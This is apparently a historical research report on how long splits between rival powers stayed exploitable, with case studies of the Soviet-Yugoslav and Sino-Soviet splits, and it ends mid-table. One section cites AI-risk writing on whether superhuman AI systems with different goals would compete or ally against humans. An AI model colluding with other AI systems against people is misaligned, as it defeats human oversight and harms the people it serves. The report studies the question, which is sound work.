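# How long splits between rival powers stayed exploitable in history

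## Why the length of a split between rivals matters

In international politics, a split is a division between powers, or between factions of one power, that lets an outsider (the third party) gain something it could not gain while they were united. Many splits begin inside a coalition, a group of powers that agree to act together, usually against somebody else, while each keeps its own government and aims. Those separate aims are why coalitions break up. When one does, a neighbour too weak to resist the whole coalition may find that part of it now wants an ally.

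A third party has a limited time to exploit a split between rivals. The rivals may reconcile, one may absorb the other, or both may see what the third party is doing and turn on it together. The window is the time between the start and end of the split, and its length can matter more than the bitterness of the quarrel. A king who needs two years to believe the news and raise an army can't exploit a split that ends after eighteen months.

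### How a third party gains

The German sociologist Georg Simmel described the general form of this situation in 1902, in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*. He called the outsider who profits the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices". This third party can gain without intervening. When two rivals hold each other in check, it can take things that either would otherwise have contested, and sometimes one rival does it a favour just to annoy the other. Simmel, for example, traced the first English laws protecting workers partly to Tory spite against Liberal manufacturers. More often, though, the third party intervenes by backing one side on its own terms.

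A third party need not be strong to profit from a split between rivals. The strength it needs depends on the gap between them, and if they are nearly equal, a very small addition decides the outcome. This is why a minor party in a hung parliament can win concessions far out of proportion to its votes. Simmel made one exception, for a third party that profits merely because it might join one side, as England did between France and Spain in the sixteenth century. He thought this took considerable power, because a force that stays at a distance and only might be used loses much of its effect.

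The advantage disappears when the rivals unite, but it can also end while they still dislike each other. Simmel gives an example from the English industry of his day, in which shipbuilders fought carpenters, and masons fought roofers, over which trade had the right to a given job. Employers could threaten each trade with the other. The proposed remedy was a fixed wage for each kind of work, whoever did it. The trades would still be rivals, but employers could no longer use the rivalry to push wages down. Dating the end of a split therefore means looking for settled terms as well as reconciliations.

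Some splits between rivals stay exploitable for a very long time. Simmel argued that English kings had unusual legal power after 1066 because the gap between Anglo-Saxon and Norman law kept the two peoples from agreeing on a common law to hold against the king. In his account, that power declined only as the two peoples merged, which took generations.

### Balance of power, and divide and rule

Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* defines the balance of power as a stable and fairly even distribution of power among the states of a region, with none so far ahead that it might dominate the rest. The belief that states work to preserve this balance is old. In *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume saw them doing so throughout ancient Greece, where every leading state sooner or later faced a confederacy against it, "often composed of its former friends and allies".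 This is encouraging for a third party, since it implies that success itself breaks up the winning side. But Charette (2020), in *David Hume's Balancing Act*, objects to modern readings of Hume as the spokesman of a universal and scientific theory. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a political scientist's post on the blog Duck of Minerva, reviews four books and concludes that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the evidence in them. So a third party would be unwise to count on a split arriving when it needs one.

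Divide and rule is the policy of keeping opponents apart to avoid facing them all at once. Julius Caesar conquered Gaul this way from 58 BC. He rewarded some tribes and frightened others, fought one enemy at a time, and got grain and auxiliary troops from Gauls who took him for an ally against their neighbours. By 52 BC many of them had understood that he meant to conquer everybody, and they united under Vercingetorix, ending about six years in which Caesar could exploit their divisions. He still won, at Alesia, but he had to beat a combined army. Duck of Minerva reported a working paper in which Brenton Kenkel, then a doctoral student, modelled a conqueror demanding tribute from several groups and argued against the view that their quarrels plainly serve the conqueror.

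In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) call the maxim a placeholder for a family of loosely related ideas, and use two standard games to sort the mechanisms. In a Stag Hunt, hunters who trust each other bring down a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a hare alone. In a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, each player gains immediately by cheating but may lose later, when the others stop cooperating. So a coalition can break up out of fear or greed. The reason probably affects how long the split lasts, since partners who parted out of mistrust may need little more than reassurance to come back.

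Simmel also distinguished between benefiting from a quarrel and starting one. The Roman historian Tacitus recorded a case in which Rome only benefited. Neighbouring tribes wiped out the Bructeri, a German people, killing more than sixty thousand while the Romans looked on; "fortune can give no greater boon than discord among our foes", he wrote. Simmel admitted that the distinction is not always clear in practice. Historians still argue over whether the British created the division between Hindus and Muslims in India. The jurist Markandey Katju dates all Hindu–Muslim rioting to after the uprising of 1857 and blames British officials for engineering it, while the historian John Keay says that the division already existed and that the British had to accommodate it to rule at all. Splits that opened without the outsider's help are more useful for measuring time, because the outsider then had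 to notice them.

A third party can also try to make a split last. Around 411 BC, during the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta, the Athenian exile Alcibiades advised Tissaphernes, the Persian governor in western Asia Minor, not to hurry the war to an end. According to Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, 1914 edition), Alcibiades argued that if one side held both the land and the sea, Persia would have no ally against it. If one side held the land and the other the sea, the Persian king could always use the less troublesome Greeks against the others, while they wore each other out at little expense to him. Tissaphernes mostly agreed. He kept the Spartan side short of money and delayed its battles by promising a Phoenician fleet that never came. Hume believed that this policy of supporting the weaker Greeks added nearly a century to the life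 of the Persian empire, and that briefly neglecting it during Philip of Macedon's rise brought the empire down. One empire is weak evidence for so exact a claim, but the mechanism is plausible.

Governments can also fail to use a split that a few people recognise, and Hume's best example is Rome. When Hannibal invaded Italy in 218 BC, Rome and Carthage were fighting over who would dominate the Mediterranean, and every state in reach had an interest in seeing that neither won outright. Agelaus of Naupactus told a congress of Greek states as much at the time, but hardly anyone acted. Philip V of Macedon stayed neutral until he had seen Hannibal's victories and then joined the winning side, which Hume thought most imprudent. The Greek republics of Rhodes and Achaea later helped Rome against Macedon and Syria. Of the princes in Roman history, only Hiero of Syracuse earned Hume's approval. Though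 an ally of Rome, Hiero had sent help to Carthage some twenty years before Hannibal's invasion, when its hired troops revolted, because he reckoned that Rome could do as it liked without a rival.

### Three kinds of split

In the record since the 1480s, third parties have found opportunities mainly in quarrels between allies, changes of side among several powers, and disputed successions inside empires.

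A quarrel between allied powers starts when partners who share an enemy fall out over leadership, doctrine or spoils, as the Soviet Union and China did in the 1950s and 1960s. In ancient Greece, Sparta and Thebes fought together in the war that defeated Athens. A generation later they were fighting each other for supremacy, and Athens, now the weaker outsider, could choose between them. Allies have good reason to hide a quarrel from their shared enemy, so the enemy tends to learn of it late.

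A state can change sides only in a system of several powers, where states regroup as their fears change. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won a great victory at Leuctra in 371 BC, then sided with Sparta. The Athenians said they did this out of generosity, but Hume attributed it to jealousy of the conquerors. In 1756 Austria left its long partnership with Britain and allied with France, its old enemy. Such a switch often ends in a treaty, which gives historians a firm date. But the other powers can realign too, and their response may close the opening.

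In a contested succession, a ruler dies and the heirs or generals fight over the inheritance. The start of such a split is easy to date, and outsiders may hear of it within weeks, but the end is harder to date. After Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, his generals fought over his empire for decades. One of them, Antigonus, looked likely to reunite it until the others combined and defeated him at Ipsus in 301 BC. Had he won, outsiders would have faced a single empire again. Instead, the partition hardened into separate kingdoms, and the succession crisis became a system of several powers with shifting alliances. In later generations, one of these kingdoms, Ptolemaic Egypt, backed first the Achaeans and then Sparta as a counterweight to the kings of Macedon.

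An average across all three would be a poor guide to any of them. A hidden quarrel between allies can last for years before an outsider believes it is real, whereas a disputed throne is obvious to outsiders and may be settled by one battle.

### Why people who study AI risk ask

The same question has come up in the study of risks from advanced AI. Suppose that several AI systems, each far more capable than people, exist at the same time and want different things. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, suggest that humans might then keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do among large ones. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues the opposite, that powerful parties can go through many rounds of bargaining in the time a weak party needs for one, so they may well have settled terms before the weak party can bargain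 again. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, discusses both competition between such systems and cooperation against humans, and leaves the formal analysis to future work. Much of this disagreement is about time, because humans could recover influence by siding with some systems against others only if the opening lasts longer than humans take to notice it and act. Such AI systems don't exist yet, so this report looks at how long splits between states stayed exploitable.

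### Reference classes and base rates

Using old cases to predict a new one takes two ideas from forecasting, the reference class and the base rate. For example, a family is having its kitchen replaced, and the builder promises to finish in six weeks. The family could study the builder's schedule, or it could ask the twenty neighbours who have had the same job done. Fourteen of them waited more than ten weeks. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the past cases similar enough to the new one to predict it. The base rate is how often something happened across the class, in this case fourteen in twenty. A base rate can also be a length of time, such as the twelve weeks a typical kitchen in the building took. A sensible family starts from these figures and then adjusts for whatever is unusual about its own kitchen.

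The method has two well-known weaknesses, and both are worse when the cases come from history. The first is that somebody has to decide which cases are similar. Kitchens in the same building are an easy choice, but it is much less clear that a dispute between Ottoman princes belongs with a dispute between Communist parties, or that either belongs with a dispute between machines. The second is that people hear about some cases more than others. Neighbours like to talk about the renovation that took a year, and historians have written much more about splits that an outsider exploited brilliantly than about quarrels that ended in a month, before anyone could use them. A list drawn from famous examples will therefore probably make splits look exploitable for longer than they usually were.

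An estimate has to begin with the dates when each split opened and closed. The next step is to measure how long outsiders took to accept that the split was real and how much longer they took to act on it. A handful of well-documented cases could mislead, so the results need checking against larger datasets on alliances and rivalries. They also need correcting for how exploiting a split affects its length, since the Gauls might not have united so soon if Caesar had left them alone. The last step is to ask how far the figures apply to AI systems, which may quarrel and make peace much faster than any government.

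## How to date a split: opening, recognition, first use and closing

Measuring a split takes four dates. The opening (t0) is the day the division begins, and recognition (t1) is the day the third party's decision-makers accept that it is real. First use (t2) is the day of their first effective step. The closing (t3) is the day the rivals make peace, merge or unite against the third party. Subtraction gives four lengths of time:

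- the window, W = t3 − t0
- the recognition delay, R = t1 − t0
- the action delay, A = t2 − t1
- the remaining time, U = W − R − A, which is the same as t3 − t2

A third party can use the split only if R + A is less than W. For the king who needs two years to respond to an eighteen-month split, U is minus six months. Even a positive U may be too short, since a third party can gain little in three weeks.

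A split's exploitable period is hard to measure because each date has at least two reasonable candidates, which can be years apart. The Soviet-Yugoslav quarrel that began in 1948 is a good case to work through because historians have papers from both sides and from London and Washington.

### The opening: a private quarrel or a public break

Few splits have as clear a public date as the one between Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. On 28 June 1948 the Cominform, the body through which Moscow directed Europe's main Communist parties, adopted a resolution expelling Yugoslavia's Communists, and the Soviet press printed it the next day. Under Josip Broz Tito, the Yugoslav Communists had come to power largely through their own guerrilla war against the German occupation, and outsiders had generally taken them for Moscow's most loyal allies in Eastern Europe.

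The two governments had been quarrelling in private for months. *The Tito-Stalin Split* (Perović, 2007) reconstructs the dispute from Soviet archives. In January Tito arranged to station troops in Albania without asking Moscow. On 1 February the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wrote to him of "serious differences" over foreign policy. On 10 February Stalin rebuked Yugoslav and Bulgarian delegates in Moscow and ordered their countries to merge. Tito's inner circle met secretly on 19 February and rejected the merger. The Soviet Union withdrew its military advisers on 18 March and sent a long letter of accusation on 27 March.

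The best private date is probably 19 February 1948. Until then Tito had apologised when Moscow complained, but that day he refused a direct order for the first time. Using this date puts the opening about four months earlier, which matters because recognition took only days. One argument against it is that a split has to let an outsider gain something, and Tito wasn't looking for help from the West that spring.

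### Recognition: the first analyst or the head of government

Somebody usually sees a split coming. In February 1947 John Cabot, the American chargé d'affaires in Belgrade, warned of a possible break, and in July he wrote that conflicts of interest with Russia were inevitable. Marten van Heuven writes in his *Introduction* to the National Intelligence Council's *From "National Communism" to National Collapse* (2006) that Dean Acheson, then second in command at the State Department, is said to have written "rubbish" across the July message. On 18 June 1948, ten days before the expulsion, another chargé, Borden Reams, told Washington he was convinced that a definite split existed. If one diplomat's conviction counted as recognition, R would be minus ten days.

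R depends on when people who can change policy accept the news. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, largely drafted PPS 35, a paper dated 30 June 1948. It concluded that there might now be, for the first time, a Communist state independent of Moscow. The department cabled the paper's conclusions to its posts abroad the same day, according to Hickerson's memorandum of November 1948. The cable went out two days after the public break.

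Washington recognized the Soviet-Yugoslav split quickly because Moscow announced it. American diplomats guessed in a State Department telegram of 1 July 1948 that the rift had become too serious to hide and that the Kremlin may have feared the Yugoslavs would make it public first. Washington later needed several years to piece together the split between the Soviet Union and China from hints.

Officials took longer to believe that the split would last. According to the British Cabinet's conclusions of 1 July 1948, the foreign secretary discussed what might follow "if there were no reconciliation". By 9 July the CIA thought a reconciliation was becoming less likely, and in a November estimate American intelligence called an early one highly unlikely. Some officials still had doubts a year after the expulsion. In a telegram of 29 July 1949, the American ambassador, Cavendish Cannon, complained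 that the Defense Department seemed to think the break was of "ephemeral utility" at best, and perhaps a hoax. If recognition requires every department to agree, it came at least thirteen months after the expulsion.

A reasonable compromise is to date recognition by when the head of government acts on the split. According to the State Department, President Truman approved looser export controls for Yugoslavia on 18 February 1949, a decision that made sense only if the country's split with the Soviet Union was real. He may well have believed in the split earlier, but a decision is usually easier to date than a private belief.

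### First use: a message or a binding deal

On 29 June 1948 the American military and naval attachés in Belgrade, Partridge and Sweetser, urged the "boldest possible exploitation" of Tito's defection, but in the same telegram they advised only propaganda until the Yugoslavs asked for help. The Yugoslavs were in no hurry to ask. The CIA expected Tito to avoid the West while he still hoped for terms from Moscow, because any contact would spoil his chances. On 30 June the British Embassy in Belgrade predicted that he would be even tougher on the West for a while to prove he was a good Communist. It saw no reason to change British policy.

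So Washington waited. In August Cannon reported that the time was "not yet ripe" for open economic intervention. When Yugoslavia tried to buy American oil-drilling equipment, Reams objected in September that the Yugoslavs only wanted to replace what the Soviets had taken away. In November the State Department still refused the sale, because the equipment was on a list of goods that Americans could not export to Eastern Europe.

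The first step in exploiting a split could be a message. On 7 December 1948 the State Department authorised its diplomats in Belgrade to say that the United States would carefully consider any Yugoslav proposals, provided the Yugoslavs raised the subject. This cautious message gave Tito nothing he could use, but the looser export controls of February 1949 let him buy goods he urgently needed. In a telegram later that month, the department described the looser controls as an immediate way to keep up his resistance to the Cominform.

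Larger steps followed. In 1949 Washington agreed to sell Yugoslavia a $3 million blooming mill, which rolls steel ingots into thick bars. TIME's *Foreign Relations A Little Closer* reported that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson had fought the sale for months because, in his view, a Communist is a Communist. In early September, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Economic Aid for Jugoslavia*, Yugoslav officials said that the Export-Import Bank, an American government lender, had approved a first loan of $25 million for mining machinery. On 14 November 1951 the two governments signed an agreement on military aid. A historian could defend either the cautious message or this agreement, signed almost three years later, as the first use of the split.

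### The closing: reconciliation or loss of advantage

Stalin died in March 1953. His successor as party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, flew to Belgrade on 26 May 1955 and called the old charges against Yugoslavia a fabrication. On 2 June the Soviet and Yugoslav governments signed a declaration promising to respect each other's sovereignty and not to interfere in each other's affairs. If a closing means that the rivals made peace, 2 June 1955 is the obvious date.

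By then Washington had gained a good deal. Tito had stopped helping the Communist guerrillas in the Greek civil war, who, Perović notes, depended substantially on Yugoslav support to survive. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on the steel mill counted the end of that support among the benefits of an independent Yugoslavia. It also argued that selling Tito a mill while refusing similar ones to Poland and Czechoslovakia would make an impression on both countries. In 1954 Yugoslavia and Italy reached a provisional settlement over Trieste, the port they both claimed. Baev's *US Intelligence Community Estimates on Yugoslavia (1948-1991)* found that American analysts in the mid-1950s even thought the West could rely on the Yugoslav army in a war with the Eastern bloc. It is hard to say how much of this was due to American aid. Tito had his own reasons to drop the Greek guerrillas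 once they had to choose between him and Stalin, and van Heuven concludes that Western assistance never gave the West a decisive influence over him.

The main advantage outlasted 1955. Yugoslavia didn't rejoin the Soviet bloc, and in the early 1960s the State Department's *Airgram From the Embassy in Yugoslavia* still described support for Yugoslav independence as American policy. Van Heuven follows that policy to 1991, when the country broke up. Dating the closing by the loss of advantage could therefore place it at the end of the Cold War, giving a window of about four decades.

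### The same split under two coding rules

A coding rule fixes in advance which candidate to use for each date, so that nobody can pick the one that suits their argument. Two rules are enough to show the range.

Under the lenient rule, a split opens at the public break. Recognition by the officials who make policy is enough, and the first material concession counts as first use. Under the strict rule, a split opens at the first serious defiance, even if it is secret. Recognition requires a decision by the head of government, and first use requires a formal military commitment. Under both rules, the split closes at the first public settlement between the rivals' leaders.

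| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opening (t0) | Expulsion, 28 June 1948 | Tito refuses the merger, 19 February 1948 |
| Recognition (t1) | Kennan's paper, 30 June 1948 | Truman's decision, 18 February 1949 |
| First use (t2) | Looser export controls, 18 February 1949 | Military aid agreement, 14 November 1951 |
| Closing (t3) | Belgrade declaration, 2 June 1955 | Belgrade declaration, 2 June 1955 |
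| Window (W) | 2,530 days (6 years 11 months) | 2,660 days (7 years 3 months) |
| Recognition delay (R) | 2 days | 365 days (1 year) |
| Action delay (A) | 233 days (nearly 8 months) | 999 days (2 years 9 months) |
| Remaining time (U) | 2,295 days (6 years 3 months) | 1,296 days (3 years 7 months) |

The strict rule makes the window four months longer but shortens the remaining time by almost three years. Delay takes up 9 percent of the window under the lenient rule and 51 percent under the strict one. Washington had time to use the split under both rules, so that conclusion is fairly safe, but the claim that it had "about six years" depends heavily on whether export licences count as a first step. I think they should here, because the goods helped Tito hold out. A trade concession would be a much less convincing first step if one side faced an invading army.

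### How dating goes wrong

Hindsight can make a split seem to have opened earlier than it did. In 1952 Tito told his biographer that friction with the Soviet leadership went back to 1941, the start of the Yugoslav revolution. By then he wanted the break to look like the result of Yugoslavia's own path to socialism. Perović finds no sign in the Soviet documents that the relationship was seriously at risk before the end of 1947. Using Tito's date would increase the recognition delay from two days to seven years.

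Hindsight also makes early warnings look better than they were. The historian Robert Blum called Washington's surprise in 1948 a major intelligence failure. Van Heuven is more forgiving, because a Communist ruler could change policy on a whim and Washington then had no system for turning scattered embassy reports into a forecast. Cabot rightly saw that nationalism would drive the Yugoslavs, but historians quote him because the split happened, and they have much less reason to look up diplomats who predicted splits that never did.

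Timelines also tend to place events too close to the famous date. The National Intelligence Council's timeline dates the end of Tito's support for the Greek Communists to July 1948, a month after the Cominform expelled Yugoslavia. Yet in February 1949 the State Department was still considering when to raise the matter with him, and thought it too early to seek a firm promise. In July 1949 Tito announced that he was closing the border with Greece, so the timeline seems to be a year early.

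Another mistake is to treat a gradual cooling as a single event. Even this split, which included an expulsion, deepened in stages. In July 1948 the CIA noticed that Moscow and most of its satellites were keeping up the fiction that the dispute was between parties rather than governments, which left room for a deal. The Soviet government told Tito's government only in 1949 that it regarded it "not as a friend and ally but as an enemy", in a note quoted in TIME's *Communists No Words Left*. Where no expulsion or treaty marks the break, giving an earliest and a latest date is more honest than giving one exact day.

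The opposite problem at the end of a split is that a truce can look like a closing. A CIA study of Soviet policy found that Moscow had aimed to bring Yugoslavia back into the bloc since before Khrushchev's visit. According to the study, the two states could have avoided serious conflict if Moscow had accepted a neutral Yugoslavia and the Yugoslavs had meddled less in the satellites. They quarrelled again after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and over the Yugoslav party's programme in 1958. Perović dates the full reconciliation to after Mikhail Gorbachev's visit in March 1988. The declaration of June 1955 is still the most usable closing date, because it was public and came from the leaders themselves, but the resulting length of about seven years is better read as a minimum.

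## Measuring the delay in recognition: the West and the Sino-Soviet split, 1950-1963

Washington accepted Tito's break with Stalin within two days because Moscow announced it. The Soviet Union and China instead kept up a show of unity for years, so American officials had to infer their split from small differences in what the two sides published. A few intelligence analysts wrote about friction as early as 1952, but the State Department's leaders didn't treat the split as lasting until January 1962.

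### How the alliance came apart

Early in 1950, Mao Zedong, whose Communists had just won the Chinese civil war, was in Moscow for hard bargaining over a treaty of alliance. For part of his stay Stalin refused to see him, and when Mao tried to telephone Stalin's apartment, he was told only that Stalin was not at home. Ford, in *The CIA and Double Demonology*, traces Chinese resentment of Moscow much further back. Tsarist Russia had taken more than 500,000 square miles that China claimed, and Stalin had given far more military aid to Mao's enemy, Chiang Kai-shek, than to Mao.

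The two governments nevertheless cooperated. In *American Perceptions of Sino-Soviet Relations*, Song (2018) notes that historians call the years from mid-1953 to mid-1956 the golden age of the alliance. Khrushchev sent thousands of specialists to help China build up its industry.

On 25 February 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's brutality and personality cult to a closed session of the Soviet party congress. Mao had modelled his economic policies on Stalin's, so the attack undermined him too. Khrushchev also proposed peaceful coexistence with the West, meaning competition without war, while Mao wanted to keep up the revolutionary struggle.

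In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a crash programme of industrialisation, and moved the peasants into communes, collectives that ran all rural production. Soviet officials said nothing about this rival road to communism. On 23 August China began shelling Quemoy, a coastal island still held by Chiang's government on Taiwan. Mao had met Khrushchev three weeks earlier without telling him of the plan. Moscow backed China in public but thought it reckless, and suspended deliveries for the Chinese nuclear weapons programme. In the autumn of 1959 Khrushchev urged the Chinese to reduce hostilities over Taiwan, and Zhou Enlai, China's premier, replied that Taiwan was an internal affair.

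In July 1960 Moscow ordered its experts to leave China within the month. That November, at a conference of 81 Communist parties in Moscow, Deng Xiaoping, a senior Chinese leader, called the Soviet party opportunist and revisionist and declared that China must go its own way. By the summer of 1963 the two parties were insulting each other openly. On 18 July the CIA wrote in *Implications of the Sino-Soviet Rupture for the US* (1963) that for most practical purposes there was now "an open split".

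This split has no clear opening date. Historians mostly choose Khrushchev's speech of February 1956, and a CIA memorandum of July 1963 likewise described a rupture that had been developing for about seven years. Yet *The Sino-Soviet Dispute on World Communist Strategy*, a 1960 CIA study, had dated the start to about autumn 1957. If the opening must be a first serious act of defiance, the shelling of Quemoy is probably the best choice, because Mao risked a war with the United States without consulting the Soviet Union, which might have had to fight it. The public break of 1963 is too late to use as the opening, because Washington already knew about the quarrel and the recognition delay would be negative.

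### What the analysts wrote

CIA analysts compared Soviet and Chinese broadcasts and newspapers. On 30 April 1952 they issued a short study of how the two countries' propaganda differed on Soviet aid to the Chinese army in Korea and on China's standing in the Communist world. In 1953 three of the agency's analysts noticed that the Chinese party was claiming that Mao's theory of revolution applied to the whole colonial world, and that the Soviet response was remarkably cool. The word "conflict" first appeared in such a study in November 1954.

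Ford worked on these questions at the CIA and shared the analysts' views, so his account favours them. By Song's dates, the 1954 study came out in the middle of the golden age, which makes the early studies look less impressive. The analysts had found a real cause of trouble, but there was not yet a split that an outsider could exploit. Khrushchev may have foreseen the same trouble. According to his memoirs, he came back from China in 1954 and warned his colleagues that conflict was inevitable.

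Late 1956 is a better date for when working analysts recognised the split. After the Chinese press criticised Soviet conduct in Poland and Hungary, the CIA set up a Sino-Soviet Studies Group that brought its China and Soviet specialists together. That year the group completed its first major study of the differences between the two countries. In June 1959 it began a series called the Esau studies. The six from 1959 all dealt with China's communes, which Moscow disliked but some of its satellites admired.

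In *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), US intelligence agencies concluded, mainly from photographs, that China had begun a more ambitious weapons programme with Soviet help in the late 1950s than they had thought likely. In this important field, the alliance had been closer than Washington knew, even while the quarrel was growing.

### What the official estimates said

The government's authoritative judgments were the National Intelligence Estimates, whose wording the intelligence agencies negotiated. In September 1952, in *Relations Between the Chinese Communist Regime and the USSR*, the agencies judged that China accepted Moscow's leadership but kept some capability for independent action. This was bolder than it sounds, because most observers then saw China as a Soviet tool. The estimates Ford quotes show that the agencies' views changed slowly over the next eight years.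 They did not agree on the cause of the quarrel until the last estimate below, *Problems and Prospects in Communist China* (1963).

| Date of estimate | What the agencies jointly judged |
|---|---|
| 5 January 1956 | Common aims and Chinese dependence will prevent "any significant weakening" of ties at least through 1960 |
| 19 March 1957 | It is "highly unlikely" that either side will let conflicts of interest impair solidarity |
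| 28 July 1959 | Their interests will probably become harder to reconcile, but both will find "no feasible alternative" to the alliance |
| 9 August 1960 | Discord has increased sharply, but the forces of cohesion will stay stronger for the next five years |
| 6 December 1960 | A genuine resolution of the fundamental differences is unlikely |
| 21 February 1962 | Relations are "just short of an acknowledged and definitive split"; the chances of avoiding one in 1962 are no better than even |
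| 1 May 1963 | The dispute springs from incompatible national and party interests, and no fundamental reconciliation will take place |

The January 1956 estimate came seven weeks before Khrushchev's speech, and its forecast ran to the end of the year in which he withdrew his experts. The August 1960 estimate was out of date almost at once. Eight days later, the CIA prepared a briefing for the National Security Council, the group of senior officials, including the president and vice president, who met to decide security policy. *Sino-Soviet Relations* (1960) described efforts to achieve even nominal unity at a Communist meeting in Bucharest that June as a complete failure.

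Progress was also uneven after December 1960. Wang (2020), in *The Monolith Cracking*, found that throughout 1961 the estimates again stressed strong "cohesive forces" and treated an open rupture as unlikely. Anyone who doubts that official recognition came in December 1960 could reasonably date it to February 1962.

### What the documents of 1960 changed

Until 1960 the case for a split rested mostly on inference. That year, American and several friendly intelligence services obtained copies of the angry letters that the Soviet and Chinese parties had circulated to other Communists. They learned that Khrushchev had called the Chinese Trotskyites and "madmen" who wanted war. On 7 September the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council that the agency had a great deal of documentation. It included an 84-page Soviet directive to all Communist parties warning that China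 must fall into line or lose some or all of its Soviet aid.

By 8 December Dulles had reported that his experts found 17 issues dividing the two countries in the manifesto of the Moscow conference. (Ford calls the conference the 22nd Party Congress, but that met in October 1961.) The letters, the sudden departure of the Soviet experts from China and a year of bitter meetings explain why the agencies' judgment changed so much between August and December. Ford considers the documents the most important reason. Analysts had argued the same case for years without moving the official position nearly as far.

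The documents had much less effect on the most senior officials. On 20 October Dulles told the council that Moscow was apparently trying to get the world's Communist parties to condemn the Chinese unanimously. At the same meeting John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that he took the schism "with a grain of salt".

### Who doubted, and when

On 10 December 1959, Vice President Richard Nixon asked whether Khrushchev might be trying to build up the appearance of differences as a trick. On 22 June 1960, Nixon and the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, asked the CIA's deputy director, Charles Cabell, whether he was completely sure the difference of view was real. These were sensible questions at that point, since the letters had not yet arrived.

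Eisenhower's doubts about a split were firmer. In the 1958 crisis he felt certain that Khrushchev was behind the shelling of Quemoy. On 18 June 1960, in Taipei, Chiang Kai-shek told him that the Chinese Communists could not possibly break with the Russians. Eisenhower replied that he saw no reason to disagree, and that none of the world leaders he had met in recent months expected a split. He may have been humouring his host, but his own officials had been briefing him otherwise for at least six months.

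The new administration had to relearn much of this. One of the studies group's papers was on John F. Kennedy's desk on the first day of his presidency, according to its principal analyst. But at their Vienna meeting in June 1961, Khrushchev defended China to Kennedy at length and said that in its place he would probably have attacked Taiwan long ago. Kennedy came away believing that the Soviet Union and China were on very good terms.

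In May 1962 Kennedy asked three of his most experienced ambassadors to comment on that February's estimate. Llewellyn Thompson, in Moscow, answered on 26 May that the estimate somewhat exaggerated the likelihood of a break. George Kennan, whose staff had recognised Yugoslavia's defection almost overnight in 1948, expected relations to ease in the coming months because the confrontation with the West left the two powers little choice but to remain partners. Charles Bohlen was inclined to agree with Kennan, though he saw no sign that the basic dispute was being settled.

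Thompson was partly right, since no formal break came in 1962 and in May 1963 the agencies still said one could happen at any time. Kennan's forecast was less accurate. Prozumenschikov's *The Sino-Indian Conflict, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Sino-Soviet Split*, which draws on Russian archives, describes 1962 as a year in which the discord intensified further. By March 1963 Kennan, then ambassador in Belgrade, was passing on Tito's complaint that he could not understand why the Americans underestimated the rift.

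McCone doubted the split longest. On 31 July 1963, by then director of the CIA, he told the council that the differences were very great but not very deep, and that he did not expect a final break. His own agency had described an open split thirteen days earlier.

### Why recognition took so long

Much of the evidence was hard to interpret because Moscow and Beijing criticised each other indirectly, by attacking somebody else or arguing over historical precedents. In April 1960 the Chinese journal Red Flag published "Long Live Leninism", an attack on Soviet policy that criticised only Tito by name, and many observers doubted that it meant anything new. Officials also wrongly assumed that Khrushchev had approved China's plan in the Quemoy crisis, because he had just been in Beijing and then wrote to Eisenhower in China's support.

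Senior officials at the CIA also softened what the analysts wrote. Ford, who wrote the first draft of the August 1960 estimate, recalls that some board members of the CIA's estimates office were reluctant to commission it and insisted on weaker language while the agencies were negotiating the text. One analyst who refused to give up his views received a bad performance report and left his office. A senior official elsewhere in the CIA tried to have the studies group disbanded. Still, some of the caution was reasonable. Song points out that the estimators also wanted to avoid wishful thinking, and people want to believe that their enemies are splitting.

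Some experts had a theory that ruled out a real split. At a CIA meeting in 1960, specialists in Communist doctrine told Ford and his colleagues that they had "19th-century minds" because they thought the two states were quarrelling over national interests. The specialists said the quarrel was only what Marxists called a "nonantagonistic" contradiction, the kind that Communists could resolve among themselves. *Authority and Control in the Communist Movement*, a 1961 intelligence estimate, summarised the official Communist belief that the parties could have no basic conflict because their states had abolished the class interests that cause wars. The specialists knew this doctrine well but gave too much weight to what Communists said about themselves. The analysts who saw the split first tended to know Chinese history, including the territory China had lost to Russia and Mao's rise to power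 largely without Moscow's help.

American politics made it dangerous for officials to suggest that China and the Soviet Union might split. After the Communists won in China, Republicans accused the Truman administration of losing the country, and Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against alleged Communists drove many China specialists out of the State Department. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, it seemed obvious that the Communist countries were a single hostile bloc. Before that, opinion in Washington had been more open. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson said publicly that the Soviet Union was trying to annex parts of China, and soon afterwards he noted that Mao was reportedly very unhappy with Soviet demands. Song argues that events abroad shaped policy more than McCarthy did, and that lower-ranking intelligence officers kept a variety of views alive. That fits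 the pattern of the 1950s, when analysts could write about a quarrel but had trouble getting senior officials to act on it.

### The theory that the quarrel was staged

A small group in the CIA denied that the split was real, and continued to do so for some years after 1963. Most of them worked for James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence. A Soviet defector, Anatoly Golitsyn, had convinced Angleton that Moscow and Beijing were staging the dispute to deceive the West.

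The theory that the split was staged was hard to refute with more angry speeches or even angry letters, because a good deception would produce those too. The damage to China counts heavily against it. By May 1963, the agencies estimated, China had received no advanced aircraft or submarine parts from the Soviet Union for two and a half years. It had stopped making fighter aircraft, and the loss of Soviet technicians had helped to disrupt its industry during a famine. In July the CIA wrote that the losses China had accepted in defying Moscow were perhaps the best illustration of its ill feeling. Two governments might stage an argument, but it is much harder to believe that one of them would wreck its own air force to make the argument convincing. After the two countries fought on their border in 1969, very few people still believed the theory.

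### Three recognition delays

The table measures the recognition delay for three groups from two possible opening dates.

| Who accepted the split | Recognition (t1) | R from Khrushchev's speech, 25 February 1956 | R from the shelling of Quemoy, 23 August 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
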